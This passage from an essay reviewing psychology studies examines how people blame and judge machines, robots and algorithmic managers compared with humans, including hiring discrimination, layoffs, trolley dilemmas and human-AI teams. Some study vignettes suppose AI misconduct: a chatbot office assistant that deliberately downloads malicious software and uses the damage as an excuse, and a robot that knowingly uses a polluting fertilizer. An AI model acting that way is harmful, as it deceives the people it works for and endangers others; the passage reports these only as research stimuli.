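Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible, while harm avoided by luck leaves them free to blame the robot. Alternatively, people may use blame to teach, correcting the robot while there is still time and turning to whoever controls it once the damage is done. Participants were also less willing to say that the harmful robot knew what it was doing, although the story stated that it did. Stuart and Kneer think this is why participants blamed it less, but it is equally possible that people who want a human culprit play down what the robot knew.

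In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, the same researchers, Kneer and Stuart, tested which abilities make a machine seem blameworthy. They told all 347 participants that the robot Jarvis was aware of a 20% risk of pollution and used the fertilizer anyway, but they varied the robot's abilities. The simplest Jarvis had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more capable version had those concepts too, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people think. The most capable version also had something like emotions, having learned "distress" from a low battery or an overheating motor.

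Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and were much less willing to say it knew of the risk. The quasi-emotions had no further effect on these judgments. But participants rated all three robots' use of the fertilizer about equally wrong.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that "theory of mind", the ability to reason about other minds, is the threshold for blame. Their design doesn't isolate this ability, because the more capable robot gained language and the concepts of pollution and health at the same step. The description of the simplest robot is also slightly incoherent, since it is hard to see how a robot with no concept of pollution could be aware of a 20% chance of it. The experiment does establish that blame depends on more than causing harm, because all three robots did the same thing with the same result but were not blamed equally.

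The experiment also bears on Véliz's claim that moral agency requires feeling, because ordinary people apparently do not require a machine to feel much before they blame it. But a robot that associates distress with a low battery has only an analogue of an emotion, so the experiment does not show how people would judge a machine they believed could suffer.

### Harm, intention and omission

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) used a wider range of scenarios, dozens in all, from car accidents to the misuse of a national flag. They assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about either a human or a machine. They conclude that people judge a machine mainly by how harmful the result seems, but judge a human by the combination of harm and intention. They also conclude that people see human intentions as either strong or almost absent, but rate machine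 intentions within a narrow range.

Together these principles explain why people sometimes blame the human less and sometimes the machine. When a crash is obviously an accident, readers forgive a human driver, who seems to have meant no harm, but they don't make the same allowance for a self-driving car. When the act looks deliberate, the human seems fully malicious and the machine does not, so readers blame the machine less.

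Blame also depends on the kind of harm. Participants judged machines more harshly than humans in scenarios with physical injury, but the reverse was true in scenarios with unfair treatment, including biased hiring. Differences in perceived intention explain most of the result for unfairness but not the result for injury. Discrimination by a human suggests prejudice, which few people attribute to a scoring rule. I know of no equally simple explanation for why a machine that injures someone seems worse than a person who does.

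These principles rest partly on statistical models that relate people's moral judgments to their ratings of harm and intention. Such models cannot establish whether people form the ratings or the judgments first. A person who already disapproves of a machine may rate the harm higher to match that disapproval.

Stuart and Kneer's potato story seems to contradict the result for physical injury, since polluted groundwater made people ill and participants blamed the robot less than a human. Part of the explanation may be that the studies measured different things. Hidalgo and colleagues report that people found the machines' actions more harmful and immoral, whereas Stuart and Kneer's gap appeared in blame for the robot itself, Jarvis. The potato story also names a company that put the robot in charge, so readers had an obvious human to blame instead. Neither difference fully explains the conflict,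 and there may be no general rule about physical harm that holds across stories.

In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, gave this story to 195 students, with either a railway worker or an AI program at the switch. On a 100-point scale, the students gave the program 44 points of blame and the worker 32. It made no difference whether the actor had diverted the trolley or let it run on. But the students did not rate the program's choice as more wrong or less permissible than the worker's.

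A second group of 194 students read the footbridge version, where the only way to save the five is to push somebody off a bridge into the trolley's path. Students condemned pushing more than standing by, and it made no difference who did it. A third experiment gave the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing sets off a quick emotional reaction that overrides other considerations, while the switch leaves people calm enough to think about who is deciding. That is plausible, but they collected only moral ratings, which cannot show which mental process produced them.

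Earlier work gave omission a bigger role. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Malle, Voiklis and others found that people blamed a human more for sacrificing one person than for refraining, but blamed a robot almost as much for refraining as for acting. People seemed to expect robots to save the greater number. Komatsu and colleagues then found that neither the actor nor the action affected judgments of wrongness. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the original experiment with the same questions and 200 participants, and found a slight effect in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. They found a stronger effect when the person on the track was a relative of whoever pulled the lever. So people may want machines to act where humans should hold back, but the evidence is weaker than the early results suggested.

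In both the potato stories and the trolley switch case, people rated the act about equally wrong whether a machine or a human did it, or whether the machine was clever or simple, but they assigned different amounts of blame. Blame is a judgment about the actor as well as the act, so beliefs about what the actor is can affect it more.

The clearest case for equal treatment comes from Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*. In three studies with 628 people, they described a human and a machine who each acted independently in driving, medicine or war, and varied which of them broke a norm. Participants blamed the one who broke it more, and it made no difference to this whether the culprit was human. Meier and colleagues infer that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans once they see them as autonomous. (They also found that blame for one actor reduced blame for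 the other, which concerns how people divide responsibility between a human and a machine.)

This fits the other findings better than it first appears. Meier and colleagues' stories were about whether someone had broken a norm, which leaves readers little to work out. A trolley problem has no agreed rule, so readers must decide what the machine should do, and some may think it shouldn't be deciding at all. In an accident, they must guess at intention. People seem to judge humans and machines differently when the story leaves them something to fill in. That is a conjecture, and studies of this size could also miss a small difference.

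### Which responsibility people have in mind

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from the questions asked rather than the scenarios used. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked separately about eight senses of responsibility. They used real defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial program had scored for risk. Participants learned whether a human judge or an AI program had recommended bail or jail, and whether the defendant later reoffended. About 200 people judged humans and AI programs as advisers, and a similar number judged an imagined court where the AI program made the decision itself.

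Unlike in most of these experiments, each participant saw both humans and AI programs, four of each. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −3 to 3. The table shows how much more they agreed with a statement when it described a human rather than an AI program.

| Statement about the actor | Human over AI, as decision-maker | Human over AI, as adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Has the authority to do the job | 0.89 | 0.75 |
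| Has the skills for it | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Has it as a task | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Should ensure a good result | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Should justify the decision or advice | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Caused the result | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Deserves blame for a bad result | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Deserves praise for a good result | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Should compensate those harmed | −0.05 | 0.12 |

Humans scored reliably higher than algorithms on authority, skills, tasks and obligations. The differences in blame, causation and compensation were small enough to be due to chance. A researcher who asked these participants only about blame would have missed the gap that appeared when they were asked whose job it was to protect the defendant.

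Participants blamed humans and AI programs equally, but blame and compensation received the lowest ratings of all for both. A defendant's later crime has many causes besides the bail decision, so participants may have thought that nobody in the courtroom was much to blame. A difference can be hard to detect when ratings are low. Seeing human and AI cases side by side may also have encouraged participants to rate them consistently.

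Lima and colleagues explain the equal blame with a theory that people first consider whether the actor caused the harm. Participants did see the AI program and the human as equal causes. But under the same theory, when the harm is unintended, people then consider whether the actor had a duty to prevent it and was able to. Participants rated the AI lower on both, so they should have blamed it less. Perhaps they didn't reason in those steps when the actor was a machine.

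Participants gave human decision-makers clearly more praise than AI ones for good outcomes, but no more blame for bad ones. A measure of responsibility that combines praise and blame could therefore show a gap even where people blame humans and machines equally. I suspect this accounts for some of the average difference in Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis, which does not separate praise from blame.

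Participants in the study agreed most strongly that the decision-maker should justify the decision, and they expected this of the AI program as much as of the judge. In Shoemaker's terms, they demanded answerability from the program while granting it less authority and skill than the judge. They may have meant only that the court should be able to give the program's reasons, which is a sensible demand even though the program itself is not answerable for anything.

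### From one machine to all of them

When one person behaves badly, few people conclude that humans are untrustworthy, but they may generalize more readily from one piece of software to others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied moral spillover, in which a judgment of one individual spreads to its group. In their story, an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot, deliberately downloads malicious software and uses the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Coworkers are scolded for the lost work. In the neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and does the job.

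Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant, and assistants of that kind in general, were to do various good and bad things. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the misconduct raised the average rating for bad conduct from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants in general and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants in general. These increases were not reliably different. For the assistant that had misbehaved, the paper's text describes a larger increase for the chatbot than for the human, but the averages it reports show the reverse, with the chatbot's rating rising from 2.63 to 4.53 and the human's from 2.67 to 5.30.

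In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 people answered questions about all AIs and all humans. The AI's misconduct still lowered their opinion of AIs in general, but the human's misconduct did not lower their opinion of humanity. Participants nonetheless judged the AI culprit less harshly than the human one.

Manoli and colleagues suspect that people see AIs as an outgroup whose members are all alike. Participants also have reason to generalise less about humans, because they have met thousands of them and one more story adds little. Generalising about AI is sometimes justified, because copies of the same model share their training. Misconduct by one copy is therefore evidence about the others, though it is much weaker evidence about unrelated systems.

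The experiments show that distrust spreads from one AI to the rest, but not whether resentment does. Though people often describe such results as blame spreading, participants rated only what an assistant would be likely to do. A person can expect a car with bad brakes to fail again without blaming it. The misconduct also slightly lowered ratings of whether chatbots in general deserve respectful treatment, from 3.82 to 3.45. Ratings of human assistants fell by about as much, from a far higher starting point.

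### What a blame rating can tell us

An average blame rating of 3, on a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (a great deal), does not establish that people see an algorithm as a moral agent to some degree. The average would be the same if half the participants gave it 6 and half gave it 0.

In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), 1,153 participants across three studies read about an AI system that turned down a job applicant or gave an emergency patient low priority. They rated how much they blamed the system, its developer and the organisation using it on a scale from 0 to 6, and explained their ratings in writing. When the system gave an openly discriminatory reason, participants blamed the people behind it more but hardly changed their view of the machine. A patient's death raised blame for the machine only a little.

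How much people blamed the machine varied mainly with their view of machines. Of 993 usable explanations, 417 cited the machine's part in the decision or said it was to blame, while 174 rejected the idea that software could be to blame. Another 443 mentioned its programming or its programmers, and 194 mentioned the people who should have been supervising it. An explanation could fall into more than one group. People who pointed to the machine blamed it about 1.8 points more than others did, and those who rejected the idea blamed it about 1.4 points less. The statistical model explained 44% of the variation in blame for the machine when it included these attitudes, and 3% when it did not.

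The 44% figure somewhat overstates the support for the explanation. Someone who has just given the machine a 6 and then writes that "the system is to blame" has restated the rating without explaining it. The researchers tried to change people's view of the machine by telling some of them that it had learned without explicit rules, but this did little to make it seem more autonomous, so the causal claim remains untested. The written answers still show variation in opinion that an average hides.

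A blame rating above zero can mean several things. One participant may believe that the machine did wrong and should answer for it. Another may mean only that the fault occurred in the machine, as when we blame the brakes for a crash. Some may treat the machine and its developer as a single target, since Lima and colleagues found that people who blamed the machine blamed its developer slightly more. When asked for a rating, people who have never considered whether software can be guilty will usually give one.

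Stuart and Kneer tried to detect such figurative talk. They asked participants whether they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution, with and without quotation marks around "knew", and that Jarvis merely had information about it. Participants did not favour the cautious wordings for the robot, as they should have if they spoke of robots' knowledge only figuratively. However, they rated every wording and did not have to choose among them, so someone who thinks the robot knew only figuratively could agree with all of them.

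People blame a machine more when they see more abilities in it, as they did with the more capable Jarvis. This is the better evidence that blaming a machine sometimes means more than naming it as the cause. But it shows only what people are willing to say about a character in a story, not whether they would resent the machine or think it owed anyone an apology.

Summaries of the field share these uncertainties. In *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36 studies and found that human-like behaviour, appearance, the observer's age, culture and settings such as the military all affect how far people see a machine as a moral agent. Few of the studies measured this directly, because researchers developed a direct measure only recently, so they also treat signs such as blame as hints of perceived moral agency. Overall, they conclude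 that people grant machines an "incomplete" or "partial" form of moral agency. This could mean that a typical person sees the algorithm that dismissed Pruitt as slightly guilty, or that some of her colleagues think it is guilty and others think the idea is absurd. The written answers that Lima and colleagues collected suggest that there are plenty of people in both groups.

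## How do people judge an algorithmic manager compared with a human one?

Pruitt's colleagues might think her dismissal unfair, because she lost her job for being in hospital. They might blame Lund or the algorithm, whichever drew up the list. They might also blame the firm, which decided how to choose the ten people and whose director signed the letters. They could hold any of these opinions without the others. For example, a colleague could think the dismissal unfair but still call it an accident, or excuse the algorithm but be furious with the firm that bought it. Most experiments on algorithmic managers measure only one or two of these three opinions, which explains some of the apparent contradictions between their results.

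### Fairness and the kind of task

For *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Lee asked 228 Americans in 2016 to read one of four stories about a decision at work, made by either a manager or an algorithm. In the stories, a factory worker gets a machine part to check, a café calls in a barista at a few hours' notice, a technology company sifts applications for an engineering job, and a call centre rates an employee from recordings of his calls. Lee classed the first two tasks as mechanical and the last two as needing human skills, and a pilot survey of 21 people supported this. Participants rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7.

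| Decision | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: manager | Trust: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning a repair | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Calling in a worker | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Sifting job applications | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Rating an employee's calls | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

The differences for the two mechanical tasks could be due to chance, but those for the other two are far too large for that. Lee had expected people to judge an algorithm fairer than a human manager at hiring and evaluation because it has no favourites, and a few participants did give that reason. But many more thought it would miss whatever it could not count, such as personality, or reject a good applicant who had not used the right keywords.

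Even where the ratings were equal, the reasons differed. Participants thought it fair for a manager to assign the repair because assigning work is a manager's job, and they assumed a manager knew who would do it well. They thought it fair for an algorithm to assign it because the algorithm would be efficient and apply the same rule to everyone. Some participants did not fully trust the algorithm because it might have a glitch, but nobody mentioned that the manager might make a mistake.

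Participants thought that the job applicant and the call-centre worker would feel worse if an algorithm judged them. Some found the idea demeaning, and one wrote that the applicant "would feel like a machine being chosen by a machine." Lee had also expected people to react less emotionally to an algorithm, since it has no intentions.

Nobody in the hiring and call-centre stories had yet lost a job or received a bad rating. Lee asked how fair it was that an algorithm evaluated the worker, so the ratings reflect what people thought of that arrangement, not of a wrong decision. Each average also comes from only about thirty people. Lee expected opinions about which tasks need human skills to change, as they had with speech recognition. People who now talk to language models every day may no longer assume that software cannot follow a phone call. But drawing up a dismissal list is more like rating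 calls than assigning repairs, so some of Pruitt's colleagues might object to a formula doing it even if every record were correct.

### Discrimination without a motive

Amazon once developed a job-screening algorithm that marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company scrapped it and said it had never used it. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues based eight studies on this case in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2023).

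In the main experiment, 770 Americans read about a software company that hired almost no women because the first reviewer of its applications rated women lower than men. For half the participants, the reviewer was a human-resources specialist, and for the other half it was a self-learning program called SigmaEvalu8. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the reviewer's discriminatory actions. The average was 73 for the specialist and 61 for the program.

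People are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, which Bigman and colleagues call the algorithmic outrage deficit. The difference among their first 240 participants could have been due to chance, so they registered a plan to recruit more. Five further studies found the same pattern with discrimination by race, age or gender. The effect was smallest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, in a sample of about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population. That is probably the best estimate of its size, and it means most people are still outraged when an algorithm discriminates.

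Their explanation is that outrage depends on motive, and people doubt that a program dislikes women. Participants rated the specialist's prejudice at 75 and the program's at 59. In a statistical model that controlled for these ratings, whether the culprit was human made no difference to outrage. Like Hidalgo and colleagues' models, this one cannot show which judgment people made first, so Bigman and colleagues also tried to change the apparent motive directly.

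In one experiment, 783 people in the United States and Canada read about discrimination by either a human specialist or a program. Some learned that the program came from a company notorious for treating women badly, and others that it came from a company founded by women and known for equal pay. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage at the program averaged 5.83 when it came from the sexist company, 5.52 when the story did not mention the programmers, and 4.96 when it came from the egalitarian company. Outrage at the human specialist averaged 5.85, almost the same as for the sexist company's program. This supports the explanation, although Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may simply have been angry at the sexist company.

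The other test did not come out as predicted. All 737 participants read about a program, described either as having tastes and opinions like a human recruiter's or as a tool that calculates. The human-like program seemed more prejudiced (60 against 46 out of 100), but outrage was 52 for both. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people also trust and forgive a human-like program more, and that this cancels the extra anger. That may be right, but they proposed it after their prediction had failed. Together, the two tests show that motive matters but is not the only factor.

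Ignorance of how software works does not seem to explain the deficit. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, it appeared only in those who rated their knowledge of AI as average or better. People who know more about AI may find it harder to imagine that a program bears them ill will, but the survey did not ask about motives.

In the first of the eight studies, participants gave the program 80 out of 100 for having discriminated against women and the specialist 89, although both stories said that women received lower ratings. So when people see no prejudice, they are also slightly less willing to say that discrimination took place.

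### Layoffs in China

Hu, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with 176 people in China and found a larger difference (*Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, 2026). In one of their three stories, which resembles the warehouse case, a company lays off staff to save money. An AI system or a human-resources manager runs the whole process, and more than 80% of those dismissed are over 35. The other two stories involve a preference for graduates of prestigious universities and a promotion round that favours men.

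The researchers measured moral judgment, emotion and willingness to act separately, each on a scale from 1 to 7. In the layoff story, moral judgment averaged 4.78 for the AI and 5.22 for the manager, emotion 4.44 and 5.39, and willingness to act 4.18 and 5.28. Across all three stories, the gap between the AI and the manager was about twice as large for emotion and for willingness to act as it was for judgment. Participants mostly agreed that the AI had done something wrong, but they were less angry at it than at the manager and less willing to act.

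Hu and colleagues attribute this to how much people perceive a mind in the decision-maker, including the ability to feel as well as to plan. In one experiment, some participants read an article about a chatbot that seemed to know it was being tested and wanted more freedom, while others read a history of machines. When an AI then discriminated against women, the first group's reaction averaged 5.30 and the second group's 4.79. In another experiment, an article about AI systems with emotions raised the average from 4.11 to 4.89. Similar articles about insightful or sensitive people did not change reactions to a human culprit.

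The result for emotions conflicts with Kneer and Stuart's experiment, in which a robot's quasi-emotions did not increase the blame it received. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because people who attribute more thought to a machine also tend to attribute more feeling to it. In a survey of 376 people, also run by Hu and colleagues, ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.83. An article about an AI's emotions may therefore also have made it seem more intelligent.

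### Giving the machine a face

Hu and colleagues then tried to make people react more strongly to an AI's discrimination. They divided 213 people into four groups and gave them something to read before the hiring story. One group read a text in which a driving assistant introduced itself by name and spoke of its mission. Another read that AI decisions are objective and easy to trace, which was meant to raise expectations. A third group read both texts, and the last read a dry history of AI.

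Reactions averaged 3.55 in the history group, 5.07 after the human-like text, 4.85 after the text that raised expectations, and 5.64 after both. These increases are large, but this may be partly because the history group was unusually calm. In the two earlier experiments, people who had read neutral texts before the same story averaged 4.79 and 4.11. No group read about a human culprit, so the experiment cannot show that the texts closed the gap between reactions to an algorithm and to a human.

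It is also unclear who would benefit from a text that makes software seem more like a person. It may make readers angrier at the software, but the people who could compensate a rejected applicant work for the firm. The article about the chatbot made people angrier partly by suggesting that the chatbot was conscious, which nobody has established.

People can also judge a robot manager less harshly when it is human-like. Fousiani, Cremer and colleagues (2026), in *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises*, asked 258 British employees to imagine working for a robot. Some imagined a machine called Robo3000, which they could reach only by chat. Others imagined a robot called Lily or Noah Adams, with a human-like face and an office down the hall. The robot had promised either pay rises and bonuses or training and personal support, but after two years it had delivered none of what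 it promised.

Employees thought all of these outcomes unfair, but they judged the broken pay promise most harshly when it came from the machine-like Robo3000. Its average fairness rating was 1.88, against 2.42 when the humanlike Lily or Noah broke the same promise. For broken promises of support, the averages were 2.38 for Robo3000 and 2.21 for Lily or Noah. Fousiani and colleagues think that people expect a machine to be exact about pay and are more forgiving of one that seems human. They had predicted that broken promises of support would seem worse, but changed the prediction before a second experiment with 248 employees. In that experiment, participants saw the machine-like manager that broke pay promises as more rigid, and those who saw more rigidity found the treatment less fair. Neither experiment included a human manager, so they don't show whether people would have judged one less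 harshly.

These findings conflict with the Chinese ones less than they seem to, because the studies asked different questions. Hu and colleagues asked how strongly people condemned a discriminatory decision, while Fousiani and colleagues asked whether employees had received what they had earned. Human-like features may make a machine seem more capable of malice but also easier to forgive for an honest mistake. Fousiani and colleagues warn that firms that encourage staff to treat software as a person may make it less clear who is accountable.

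People also apply their prejudices to an AI manager with a face. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2025) reports an experiment in which teams of three solved a short puzzle, and then a manager, who was human or AI and male or female, gave one member a small bonus. Participants rated the manager more highly if they received the bonus and less highly if they did not. For both human and AI managers, the increase was larger and the drop smaller when the manager was male. Trinity College Dublin (2026), summarising the published version, highlights the harsher reaction to a female AI manager who gave no award, though the decision was identical.

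In this experiment, unlike the others, participants really did win or miss a small bonus. The results also suggest that people don't always see algorithms as neutral calculators. An AI system has no sex, so the label alone must have changed the ratings. People may be prejudiced against software that seems female even if they doubt that software can be prejudiced against women.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

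The mistake about Pruitt involved no prejudice, and people react differently to mistakes than to prejudice. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) describes a study in which 709 people from Ireland, Britain and the United States read about John, whose application for a job or a mortgage was wrongly rejected by a person or an algorithm. They rated their reactions from 1 to 5.

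| Reaction | Human's mistake | Algorithm's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake is acceptable | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Negative feelings about the consequences | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Blame for the decision-maker | 3.81 | 3.38 |
| Forgiveness | 2.75 | 2.47 |
| The decision-maker is accountable | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Train the person, or improve the algorithm | 4.17 | 4.64 |
| Fire the person, or stop using the algorithm | 2.44 | 3.38 |
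| Nothing can be done | 2.12 | 1.70 |
| Keep using the company | 2.83 | 2.80 |

Participants found the algorithm's mistake harder to accept than a human's, but they blamed the algorithm less. Renier and colleagues explain the first result by saying that people expect occasional mistakes from a person but not from a computer. It made no difference whether participants had read that the algorithm outperformed humans or only equalled them. The difference in negative feelings was small, and it weakened further when the researchers controlled for people's attitudes to technology.

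It makes sense in Strawson's terms that people would both blame the algorithm less and forgive it less, because we forgive people whom we could resent. If participants took what he calls the objective attitude to the algorithm, they would see it as something to repair or replace, and there would be little point in blaming or forgiving it. Their answers about what to do next fit this reading, but the answers for the algorithm and the human manager are not quite comparable, because a person who is fired loses their livelihood.

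People were more upset by the algorithm in this study and less outraged by it in Bigman and colleagues' studies, probably because this study involved a mistake and theirs involved wrongs that suggest ill will. This fits Hidalgo and colleagues' finding that people excuse a human's accidents more readily than a machine's but see more malice in a human's deliberate acts. The outrage deficit may therefore not apply to Pruitt. Her colleagues might find the dismissal harder to accept if a formula caused it, yet still blame the formula less than they would have blamed Lund.

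### Blame for the firm

A company that uses an algorithm may face some anger before anything goes wrong. Bigman and colleagues told 458 people how a company screened applicants and measured their outrage at the company. Outrage averaged 24 out of 100 when an algorithm did the screening and 11 when a specialist did. After people learned that the screening had favoured men, the averages rose to 65 and 60. Outrage rose less for the company with the algorithm, but it started higher, and the final difference was small enough to be due to chance.

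In a different study, 211 people compared two companies side by side and reacted slightly less harshly to the one whose algorithm discriminated than to the one whose specialist did. Blame, anger and the wish to punish averaged 54 for the company with the algorithm and 60 for the other. When the screening had instead produced unusually equal hiring, the company with the algorithm also received less praise, averaging 42 compared with 51. The Norwegian technology workers showed no reliable difference in whether they thought the company should apologise, audit itself or hire more women. Renier and colleagues' participants were equally willing to keep using the company either way.

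The difference was much larger when liability depended on intent. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men in the United States and Canada that rejected female applicants were suing under a law that, for this type of claim, requires proof of intentional prejudice. Support for holding the company liable averaged 67 if a specialist had rated the applications and 49 if the algorithm had. The participants were applying the rule they had been given, and it is hard to find intentional prejudice in a program. But jurors who looked for a motive only in the software would miss that a company can discriminate intentionally by choosing a biased program, or by keeping one after an audit has exposed the bias.

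The public may or may not judge a firm less harshly for using an algorithm, while a court that has to find intent may clear it more often. This could decide whether the worker gets any compensation.

### What less outrage means for the worker

Someone who loses a job because of a formula loses as much as someone who loses it because of a sexist manager. Lower outrage at the formula need not be a mistake, and Bigman and colleagues do not call it one. If resentment is a response to ill will, people have less to resent in a program. But outrage also moves people to punish unfairness and act together. Bigman and colleagues worry that discrimination by algorithms will go unnoticed and unopposed. Hu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were less willing to sign a petition against a discriminatory algorithm.

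Suspicion can also be useful. If Lund had drawn up the list, a colleague might have wondered whether he disliked Pruitt and asked to see her record, which would have shown her three weeks in hospital. People don't suspect a formula of disliking her, but they do suspect formulas of overlooking things. Several of Lee's participants objected that the scheduling algorithm could not take into account how far the barista had to travel or what plans he had made. Such doubts could also lead a colleague to check Pruitt's record.

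Participants in Renier and colleagues' study strongly wanted the algorithm repaired. In Pruitt's case, a repair would help the next person who falls ill, but she would not get her job back unless somebody also reopened her case. An angry colleague might think of reopening it sooner than one who sees only a software fault.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people reading about someone else. Bigman and colleagues say they do not know how the victims of an algorithm's discrimination would react. Their closest evidence is the British sample, where men were clearly less outraged at sexism by an algorithm than by a person. The drop among women was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. They had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. If the difference between men and women holds, the people an algorithm wrongs will often be angrier than those they turn to for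 support.

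## Who is blamed when a person and an algorithm decide together?

In a real firm, the software would probably score the hundred employees, and Lund would look over the scores and send ten names to the director. Colleagues who heard about Pruitt's weeks in hospital could blame Lund, the software or both. Researchers have made opposite predictions about how people divide the blame in such cases.

One prediction is that Lund can shift blame onto the algorithm. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, recounts a real example from 2020, when only 7 of more than 1,300 resident doctors at Stanford Medical Center received early doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. The list included some administrators and people who worked from home. The leadership apologised and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms". At least a hundred residents protested, chanting "Algorithm sucks", but some of their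 signs read "We don't trust them", which sounds like a complaint about people.

The other prediction is that Lund gets the blame even if he had little influence on the list. Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In the same way, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented, and so protect the technology and its builders.

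### Hiding behind the machine

People can sometimes avoid blame by delegating to other people. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, cite experiments in which this worked even when the delegate had no real power over the outcome. They used money to test whether delegating to a machine has the same effect.

In 2019, researchers gave 149 people at a German university five minutes to solve ten puzzles. The participants then chose whether their own answers or a stand-in's would count. For about half of them the stand-in was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make mistakes as often as the people in the room. A computer picked one of the ten answers, and if it was correct, somebody else earned extra money.

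That other person could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to €4. They set an amount for each possible case without knowing whether the chooser had delegated or whether the answer was correct. The table converts the experiment's play currency into euros.

| Average change to the chooser's pay | Chooser used own answers | Chooser used the stand-in's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human stand-in available, success | +€2.03 | +€2.09 |
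| Human stand-in available, failure | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
| Machine stand-in available, success | +€2.38 | +€2.70 |
| Machine stand-in available, failure | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |

After a failure, people who had relied on the machine received more than people who had relied on themselves, though the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = .041). Delegating to a human made no reliable difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

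This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Finding a reliable difference in one group but not in the other does not establish that the groups differ. The two averages for failed delegation, €1.30 and €0.83, differ by 47 cents with a standard error of about 38 cents, so chance could easily have produced the gap. People who delegated to the machine also received somewhat more when it succeeded, so participants may simply have liked the decision to use the machine, whatever the outcome. Even failure earned a reward on average, so "avoiding punishment" here means receiving a larger reward.

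The participants also did not seem to see the machine as a way to escape punishment. Of those with a machine available, 56% delegated, compared with 46% of those with a human available. This difference too could be due to chance. People mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

Feier and colleagues deliberately gave their algorithm no name, voice or face, and suspected that people would attribute more guilt to a more human-like one. Joo studied a similar idea in 2022. In Joo's first study, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled a user's African American friends as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind the AI had and divided 100 points of responsibility among four parties. On average, the programmer received 40, the company 35, the government 17 and the AI 8.

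People who saw more of a mind in the AI held it more responsible. Each extra point on the seven-point scale for mind went with about four more responsibility points for the AI and three fewer for the company, with no reliable change for the programmer or the government. The responsibility points had to add up to 100, so any increase for the AI had to come from another party. It came mainly from the company, which has the most to gain from a scapegoat.

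Joo then tried to change how much of a mind people saw in an AI. Some participants read that a university had distributed vaccines using an AI called Tay, described as a tall thirty-year-old man who has a dog, likes hiking and coffee, and names *Star Wars* as his favourite film. Others read about a nameless program. Joo concludes from the three studies that seeing a mind in an AI increases the blame it receives, but treats whether this reduces the company's blame as an exploratory question. In the first study, the people involved still carried more than 90% of the responsibility, which suggests a limit to how much blame a firm could avoid by making its software seem human.

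### The human left with the responsibility

The best evidence for the opposite prediction comes from *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), which reports four studies with 1,801 people in total. In the studies' stories, a person processes loan applications at a bank with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit later finds that the team made a mistake, but nothing in the story indicates which of the two made it.

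Participants then divided responsibility between the partners on sliders from 0 to 100, where 50 is an even split. Some imagined being the employee, and others judged somebody else. The table gives the employee's share.

| Mistake and person judged | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending, oneself (study 1) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified client finances, another employee (study 2) | about 65 | 51.4 |
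| Wrong file numbers, another employee (study 2) | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans that clients could not repay, oneself (study 3) | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discriminatory lending, oneself (study 4) | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Discriminatory lending, an employee called Jo (study 4) | 64.1 | 55.1 |

In every comparison, people held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI, usually by about ten points. The difference was smallest in the first study, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference was about as large for misfiled applications, which only made another team work overtime, as for falsified finances.

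Participants who imagined themselves in the story took less than half the responsibility when their partner was a human colleague, but about half or a little more when it was an AI. This is surprising because people usually try to avoid blame. Nyilasy and colleagues describe the result as people internalising responsibility for no good reason, since the story gave no sign that they had done anything wrong. It could equally mean that people are less willing to push blame onto an AI than onto a colleague, in which case they would be giving up an excuse more than accepting an unfair burden.

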